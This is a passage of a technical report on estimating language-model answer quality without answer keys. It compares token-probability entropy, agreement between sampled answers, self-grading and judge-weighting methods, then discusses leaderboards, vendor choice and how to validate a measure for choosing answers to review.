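A simpler method did at least as well. It uses the graded answers to choose a cut-off for one statistic, then estimates accuracy as the share of new answers on the good side of the cut-off. With the highest entropy as the statistic, the median error over all training sets was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. Both methods are reference-free only after someone has supplied answer keys or grades for the training set.

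### Batches of chat answers

For chat, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used WildBench, a collection of real user requests in 11 categories, and had GPT-5.4-Mini grade each response from 1 to 10. They replaced the classifier with a similar model that predicts grades. They trained this model on ten categories, used it to estimate the average grade in the eleventh, and repeated this for every category. The table compares the results with those from the mathematics and science test and with predictions from answer length alone.

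| Model | Average error, science and mathematics (points) | Correlation with the judge, chat | Same, from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 0.54 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
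| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | −0.22 | 0.11 |

The correlation is clearly above zero for only the first four models. Each correlation is computed from 11 categories, so even the 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.98. Success on science and mathematics doesn't predict success on chat, since Ministral 3 3B has one of the lower errors on science and mathematics but a negative correlation on chat. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't know which properties of a model make the difference. Adding length to the statistics hardly changed the results, so length doesn't explain it.

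The published correlations for single statistics suggest another explanation for the successes. For Phi-3.5-Mini, mean entropy has a correlation of +0.91 with the judge's average grade. Taken at face value, this means categories with higher entropy got better grades, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. This would make sense if small models write stories well and code badly, because a story leaves more choice of words than a program does. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation is −0.43. If this explanation is right, the entropy statistics mainly identify the type of task and may not reveal when a model gets worse at one type.

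### Good answers with low probability

Dinh and Niehues observed in speech translation that probability is split among several good options. This follows from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. If k tokens would all be correct at some position, they can't all have a probability above 1/k. With three good options, at least one must have a probability of a third or less, even in a perfect model.

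Their remedy is to add the probabilities of the good options together. At each position, the method sorts the tokens by probability and finds the last large drop, meaning one larger than both 0.005 and 30% of the higher value. The tokens above the drop form a group, and a chosen token from this group gets the group's total probability as its score. Suppose a comma, "like" and "such as" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, and no other token has more than 0.004. The last large drop then comes after "such as", so if the model chooses "like", the score is 0.83 instead of 0.28. A token outside the group keeps its own probability as its score, which is at most 0.004.

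Dinh and Niehues tested this in 19 combinations of model and dataset. The average correlation with quality was 0.08 for plain probability, 0.21 for entropy and 0.27 for the corrected score. The correction beat plain probability in all ten translation tests, but results were weaker on other tasks. For Llama 3.3 70B, all three correlations were close to zero on news summaries and school mathematics, though the automatic scores used to measure quality on these tasks may be unreliable. The correction also made quality estimates worse for very weak speech-translation models, whose most probable options were often wrong.

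The same problem limits how high a probability threshold should be. Shi and colleagues varied the minimum mean log-probability for accepting an answer. Raising the threshold to −2.5 quickly improved how well it separated good answers from bad, and raising it further helped little. Above −1, the separation got significantly worse because the threshold rejected many correct answers. They conclude that probability works better as a minimum requirement than as something to maximize.

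### Wrong answers with high probability

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time and assign it high probability. Its entropy is then low and its samples agree, so none of the measures in this section will detect the error.

The consistency results of Pinhanez and colleagues give an idea of how often this happens. For error detection, what matters is the share of a model's errors that it repeats almost every time:

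| Model | Wrong answers (%) | Same wrong answer at least 9 times in 10 (% of questions) | Approximate share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37 | 12 | One third |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 18 | 12 | Two thirds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | 17 | Nine tenths |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 31 | 29 | Nine tenths |

The three larger models make fewer mistakes than the pretrained Llama-3-8B, but they repeat most of the mistakes they make, so sampling again would expose only a small part of their errors. These repeat rates are for multiple-choice questions at a temperature of 0.7. They may be lower for questions without listed options, where wrong answers can vary more.

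### Agreement in meaning

A tester can also sample several answers and check whether they mean the same thing, instead of looking at probabilities. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind this method, that a correct answer resembles the model's other answers more than a wrong one does. The method can fail for the reason just given, but it has the advantage over token probability of counting "Charles Darwin wrote it" and "It was Charles Darwin" as the same answer.

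Another option is to prompt the model to rate its own answer. The score is either a confidence number that the model outputs, or the probability it assigns to "true" when prompted to label the answer true or false.

The table gives AUROCs from three comparison studies. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model on question answering. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) had five commercial models write code for 1,711 problems and checked the results by running tests or queries.

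| Task and model | Token probability | Agreement | True-or-false check | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.79 | – | 0.70 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.76 | – | 0.57 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking | – | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Python, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| SQL, GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

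Agreement is much better than token probability for code but not for the Llama model's short answers. The difference may come partly from the methods. Hobelsberger and colleagues use the total log-probability, which depends on answer length, whereas Bouchard and colleagues divide by length. Hobelsberger and colleagues also measured agreement on only five samples and in a separate run, where the model answered 51% of the TriviaQA questions correctly instead of 61%, so the scores they compare are not for the same answers.

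The choice of token statistic also mattered for code. Scoring Python programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro by their least likely token gave an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the average over all tokens. One wrong token can break a program but has little effect on an average over hundreds of tokens.

Measuring agreement works only if the tester can recognize answers with the same meaning. Testers usually use a small language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. On Python programs, this model put nearly all the samples into a single group, giving an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models tested. When Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whether two programs would behave identically, the AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86. Methods based on this check performed best in 11 of 15 combinations of model and programming language. They require ten extra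 samples and further calls to a judge model, though five samples gave most of the benefit.

Combining agreement with probability added little in the tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues. Multiplying an answer's total surprise by its average difference from ten other samples raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.844 on SQuAD, left it unchanged on TriviaQA, and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79 on GSM8K.

### Asking the model to grade itself

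Stated confidence is the weakest measure in nearly every comparison above. Matta and colleagues found that both stated confidence and the true-or-false check were near certainty for most answers, right or wrong. The Llama model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on GSM8K but got 65% of the problems right. The true-or-false check is more useful for code, where it beat agreement for GPT-4o on SQL.

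Asking repeatedly helps only up to a point. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two models write 128 solutions to each problem and then score them many times. For a pair of one right and one wrong solution, let p be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, which dominates when the model chooses the wrong solution almost every time. The second is the variance, which is large when the model's choice often changes from one trial to the next. If p, the probability of choosing the wrong solution, is 0.5, each part is 0.25. If p is 0.95, the squared bias is 0.90 and the variance is 0.05.

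As Buvanesh and colleagues used more computation for scoring, the variance fell but the bias levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. The share is high partly because averaging more scores makes any preference more stable, right or wrong. But further scoring wouldn't correct the errors that remain. Across mathematics, programming and puzzles, the best-scoring solution was correct less often than the set of 128 contained a correct solution, by an average of 14.3 percentage points.

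## Deciding what the measure can replace in benchmark practice

A benchmark score can help a developer choose a checkpoint, a company choose a supplier or a support team decide which answers to double-check. A probability measure can replace the benchmark in one of these jobs if it leads to equally good decisions with less work. Alternatives to it include labelled tests and other ways of ranking models without an answer key.

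### How testers rank chat models in late 2026

Leading evaluations still score models on what they produce. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, as of November 2026, describes the nine evaluations that the company combines in its Intelligence Index. None of the nine scores uses token probabilities. In one of the evaluations, Terminal-Bench 4.0, models carry out 66 command-line tasks, and a test suite checks the results. In HLE-Diamond, a language model compares the answers to 1,000 questions with reference answers. In AA-Briefcase, models work through simulated business projects and submit files, which LLM judges grade and compare.

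Log-probabilities would be hard to add to some benchmark tasks. A model may take up to 500 steps on an AA-Briefcase task and produce a spreadsheet. The log-probabilities of the model's closing message are weak evidence of whether the spreadsheet is correct.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, still ranks models by visitors' votes. According to its *FAQ*, it converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard. The ranking code is public as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

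The best models now have very close scores. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520, and places 7 to 10 were only two points apart. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of direct votes, and it takes nearly 10,000 votes to tell 51% from 50%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the gap between top models is shrinking while doubts about the reliability of benchmarks are growing. Better measures are needed, but a replacement would have to detect very small differences.

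### One-word opinions as a test of knowledge

*No Dataset Needed for Downstream Knowledge Benchmarking* (Simione, 2024) tests an idea close to that of Xia and colleagues without using log-probabilities. Simione asked ten chat models to name, in a single word, their favourite thing to discuss within a topic such as food or history. Each model answered 100 times per topic, with different random seeds. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers had similar numbers, and the 100 lists formed a matrix. Simione defines response dispersion as the number of singular values (roughly, separate directions of variation) needed to explain 95% of the variance in this matrix. It ranged from 2, when a model's answers hardly varied, to 85.

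Simione tested the hypothesis that less dispersed opinions indicate greater knowledge of a topic by having the models answer nearly 1,400 trivia questions in 12 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its grades matched Simione's on 98.4% of a sample of 970. The rank correlation between dispersion and accuracy averaged −0.59, so models with less dispersed opinions tended to be more accurate.

Simione then compared the models in pairs and chose the less dispersed model in each pair. The table shows how often this choice was right. With a tolerance of 5 or 10 points, a choice also counts as right if the chosen model is at most that many points less accurate than the other.

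| Method of choosing | No tolerance (%) | 5 points (%) | 10 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, OpenAI embeddings | 73.5 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| Dispersion, simple text similarity | 71.5 | 80.4 | 87.2 |
| Random choice | 50.9 | 59.5 | 67.5 |

Codellama-70b, a programming model, inflates these results. It had the lowest accuracy and the highest dispersion in every category, so all nine of its comparisons were easy to get right. Without it, the success rate with no tolerance falls from 73.5% to about 67%, and the average correlation weakens to about −0.44.

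The categories also differ greatly in size. Sport had the strongest correlation, −0.81, but only 14 questions, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. TV had 17 questions and Computers 29. Music had the most questions, 287, and the weakest correlation, −0.10. Without Codellama-70b, the correlation for Music becomes slightly positive, meaning that models with less dispersed token probabilities were, if anything, less accurate.

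Some models also gave uniform opinions despite low accuracy. On food, one version of Mistral-7B had the second-lowest dispersion of the ten models and the second-lowest accuracy. Post-training may have made it favor certain answers.

Yi-34B-Chat had the flatter probability curve in the preliminary study by Xia and colleagues. In Simione's experiment, it was the second or third most dispersed model in every category. The studies used different prompts, but their results are compatible because a flat curve can go with highly varied answers. Yi therefore looks like the better model when judged by its probability curve, but like one of the worst when judged by dispersion.

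### Combining several judges

Other methods without an answer key rely on LLM judges and try to identify which judges to trust. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a group of models write questions for a given task, answer them and score one another's answers. The method gives more weight to questions on which the models' scores differ widely and to judges that tend to agree with the others.

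A test of the weighting used 13 models and science questions with known answers. The weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for a plain average of the judges' scores. Weighting only the questions gave 0.94, and weighting only the judges gave 0.92. Adding a judge that scored at random lowered the plain average to 0.85 but left the weighted result at 0.95.

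With 13 models, part of the improvement could be luck. The method also depends on the judges making different mistakes. When Apartsin and Aperstein added five judges that shared one systematic error to four good ones, the bad judges formed the consensus and the ranking reversed. On summaries, the judges' average score correlated at only 0.23 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary, though that measure is a rough guide to quality.

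Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, build the differences between judges into the Bradley–Terry model. If models i and j have quality scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that judge k prefers i is

1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where γₖ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good models from bad ones. The method estimates the scores and the γ values together from the judges' verdicts. In one experiment, γ was 3.51 for the best judge and 0.046 for the worst. With a quality difference of 0.5, the first judge would prefer the better model 85% of the time and the second 51%, so the second judge's verdicts hardly affect the ranking.

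The method's ranking of 20 models from Chatbot Arena had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 when all ten judges counted equally. Three swaps of neighbouring models would give a correlation of 0.9955. The method assumes that judges make independent errors, and like CoEval it could fail if many judges share a bias. Artificial Analysis already uses a related model to weight judges for AA-Briefcase.

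| Method | Evidence it uses | Models ranked | Rank correlation with the reference order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbDiff | Log-probabilities before and after revision | 4 | 1.00 on AlpacaEval, 0.80 on MT-Bench |
| Response dispersion | 100 one-word opinions per topic | 10 | 0.59 on average |
| CoEval | Weighted scores from judges | 13 | 0.95 |
| Judge-aware ranking | Weighted comparisons by judges | 20 | 0.9955 |

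The table reverses the sign for dispersion, so a positive figure means agreement. The correlations come from different models and tasks, and models are easier to rank when they range from very weak to very strong. But more evidence supports the methods that use judges than those that measure a model's uncertainty, and judges can also be used to evaluate a model that provides no log-probabilities.

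### Choosing between two vendors' models

A company choosing a model can grade a sample of its own questions instead. Suppose one model answers 70% correctly and the other 75%, and on 15% of the questions only one of them is right. Out of 400 questions, the expected results are:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 260 | 20 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 80 |

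Give each question a value of +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.05 and the variance is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. The standard error of the average is therefore

√(0.1475/400) = 0.019

The difference of 5 points is about 2.6 times the standard error of 1.9 points. The second model would come out ahead in more than 99% of such samples, but a standard test at the 5% level would find the difference significant in only about 75% of them. Asking both models the same questions reduces the standard error, which would be 3.2 points with a separate set of 400 questions for each model.

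If grading an answer takes three minutes, grading all 800 takes 40 hours. For questions with one correct answer, the company can skip every question the two models agree on, because these don't affect the difference between their scores. That leaves at most 140 questions, or 14 hours of grading.

Measuring spread avoids the grading but requires more sampling. If both models answer each question ten times, at 500 tokens per answer, they generate 4 million tokens. That costs $200 at $50 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5 in the early-September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). One answer per question from each model would cost $20. Anthropic doesn't return log-probabilities, so the price is only a guide, but the extra $180 is much less than 14 hours of expert time would cost.

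But a measure that takes little effort is useful only if it picks the right model. Grading about 25 shared labelled questions takes two and a half hours and would identify the better of the two example models 73% of the time, as often as dispersion did in Simione's experiment. Most of Simione's comparisons were also easier. A random choice always counts as right when two models are within the 5-point tolerance, and is right half the time otherwise, so the 59.5% in the table implies that only about a fifth of the pairs were that close.

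Differences between model families add to the risk. In *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) used several models as graders on MT-Bench. The average probability a model gave to its chosen rating was 0.42 for GPT-4o, 0.63 for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.95 for Llama-2-70B. When smaller models answered the questions, the average token probability was 0.94 for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for the newer Qwen2-7B. These figures are average probabilities, not variances, but a buyer who used them to judge quality would choose the older models.

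Before replacing labels with token-probability variance, a buyer would need evidence that it identifies the better model on their own task, across the same model families. Collecting that evidence means grading answers from those models, and the grades already show which model is better. The measure therefore saves little in a one-off purchase. It could be useful to a company that makes dozens of similar choices and can test the method on the early ones.

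A general leaderboard isn't a good substitute for the company's own questions either. Apartsin and Aperstein compared six models in four areas and found three different winners. The model with the highest overall average came first only in legal analysis. With 25 questions per area, some of these wins are uncertain, but they are still a reason to draw the sample from the company's own work.

### Leaderboards and certification

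Publishing a leaderboard requires more precision than choosing between two models, because many readers will act on small differences. In early September, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1507, with a margin of error of 5 points after 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, with a margin of 4 points after 72,099 votes. Even with this many votes, the 2-point difference was too small to establish which model ranked higher.

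To replace a benchmark, token-probability variance would need to match a trusted ranking of dozens of current models from many developers, including models ranked close together. It would also have to keep matching when people try to game the score. Nobody has published evidence that it does, and many of the newest closed models don't return the log-probabilities needed to test it.

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously on Arena and release whichever they like best, which favours versions that were lucky in the vote. Arena labels the released version's score preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. A leaderboard based on spread would need a similar rule.

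The measure is least suitable for certifying that answers are correct or safe, because a model can give a false or dangerous answer with high probability every time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers fail, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen answers with no failures. A small spread in token probabilities doesn't reduce that number, because it doesn't indicate whether an answer is harmful. Random sampling also doesn't account for users who deliberately search for prompts that make the model fail.

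At most, a certifier could use spread to try to find failures sooner, by checking the most uncertain answers first. The certificate would still have to be based on graded answers.

### Following one model over time

Labelled tests are often already cheap for a developer comparing checkpoints, because once the questions have an answer key, a program can grade every new checkpoint at no extra labour cost. Successive checkpoints also tend to get the same questions right, which lowers the standard error of the difference between their scores. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on only 5% of 400 questions, that standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.

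Spread is more useful for tasks that a program can't grade, such as writing advice for customers. A developer could measure it at every checkpoint and have people grade only every tenth one. Earlier training runs with the same method should first show that spread and graded quality are correlated. Quality should have fallen in at least one of those runs, so that the developer can check whether spread would have detected the drop. Simione suggests that rising spread might indicate that a model is forgetting a topic during fine-tuning, but didn't test this.

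Finding weak topics in live traffic is a better use of the measure, because users keep asking new questions and no answer key exists. Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers a day. Grading them all at three minutes each would take 500 hours, while a program can compute within-response variance from log-probabilities recorded with the answers.

Topics differ in dispersion for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Simione's published figures show this when one compares topics within a single model. For Claude 3 Opus, topics with higher dispersion tended to have lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.5, but for GPT-4 the correlation was slightly positive. GPT-4 was least accurate on computers (82.8%), where its dispersion was tied for the lowest. Its dispersion was highest on television, where it answered 94.1% correctly. Both categories are small, so these accuracies are rough. However,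 the trained estimator in *Entropy Sentinel* also worked for some models and failed for others on chat topics.

A safer use is to compare each topic's spread with its own past values. If the spread for billing questions doubles while the questions and answer lengths stay similar, someone should grade a sample of recent billing answers. Before relying on this check, the team needs graded answers from several topics and periods showing that past drops in quality raised the spread. Some drops will still go unnoticed, so the team should also grade a few random answers from topics whose spread looks normal.

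### Choosing answers for human review

A measure can help reviewers even if it misses many errors, as long as it finds more than random selection would. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agreement between answers instead of token probabilities. Four models answered each of 130 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7, giving 520 model-prompt pairs. For each pair, the majority answer counted as the model's answer.

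| Five answers | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one different | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Reviewing only the 99 cases with disagreement would take 19% of the effort of a full review and find 60% of the errors, compared with about 19% for a random selection of the same size. The other 40 errors would still reach users, because the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

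Part of this success came from tasks that don't need the method. About 30 of the 101 errors involved instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. Arana and colleagues used a program to check whether each answer followed the rule, then measured agreement between the results. The AUROC for these tasks was 0.963, but anyone with such a program can grade the answers directly. The AUROC was lower for multiple-choice questions (0.656) and school mathematics (0.680).

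A token-probability measure with an AUROC of about 0.7 could still help choose which answers to review. If 19% of the model's answers are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, reviewing the worst-scoring 19% would find about 38% of the errors, twice as many as random selection. The measure also requires no extra sampling. Replacing random selection is justified if the measure finds clearly more errors for the same amount of reviewing and also does better than a simpler rule, such as reviewing the longest answers.

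### Validating the measure for one model and task

Whether the measure works depends on the model and the task, so users should test it under the conditions in which they plan to use it.

1. Choose the measure and the decision in advance. For example, the team may decide to review the fifth of answers with the highest within-response variance.
2. Draw a random sample of real prompts and use the same model version, prompt template and sampling settings as the product. Grade the answers without showing the graders the variance.
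3. Use half of the sample to set the threshold and the other half to test it. Compare the measure with answer length and average log-probability, which cost nothing extra.
4. Adopt the threshold only if it works on the second half, and use it only for this model and task.
5. Keep grading a small random sample of the answers that the measure accepts, since these include the errors that the model makes with confidence.
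6. Repeat the test after every update to the model, and after changes to the prompt template, the sampling settings or the kind of questions users ask.

Suppose a team grades 400 answers and uses the first 200 to set the threshold. In the second 200, the measure flags 40 answers, of which 18 are wrong. The 160 answers it accepts include another 22 wrong ones. The measure has therefore found 45% of the errors by flagging 20% of the answers. With only 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for that 45% runs from about 30% to 60%, but even the lower end is above the 20% that random selection would find on average.

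The same result also shows the measure's limits, since nearly 14% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the product's error rate can't exceed 5%, the team has to review more answers, improve the model or not use it for this task.

A smaller sample may be enough to reject a useless measure but not to approve a moderately good one. With 300 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03. With 80 right and 20 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.07, so the true AUROC could be below 0.6.

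Thresholds can also fail when the task changes. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average confidence as a grader rose from 0.417 on MT-Bench to 0.473 on another set of instructions, while Llama-3-70B's fell from 0.644 to 0.548. A fixed threshold would flag more answers from one model and fewer from the other, whether or not the models' accuracy had changed.

Updates need the same caution, including those the provider doesn't announce. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly "x" probe can detect some unannounced updates, and a fresh set of graded answers can show whether the threshold still works.

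The team shouldn't estimate the model's overall accuracy from the reviewed answers alone. In the example, 45% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers. To get a correct estimate, the team has to sample both flagged and unflagged answers and weight each group's error rate by its share of the traffic. If it divides the grading between the groups as efficiently as possible, it needs about 350 graded answers to match the precision of 400 chosen at random, which is about an eighth less labelling. The probability measure helps more in deciding which of 10,000 daily answers to check, because the same reviewers find more than twice as many errors as they would by checking answers at random.
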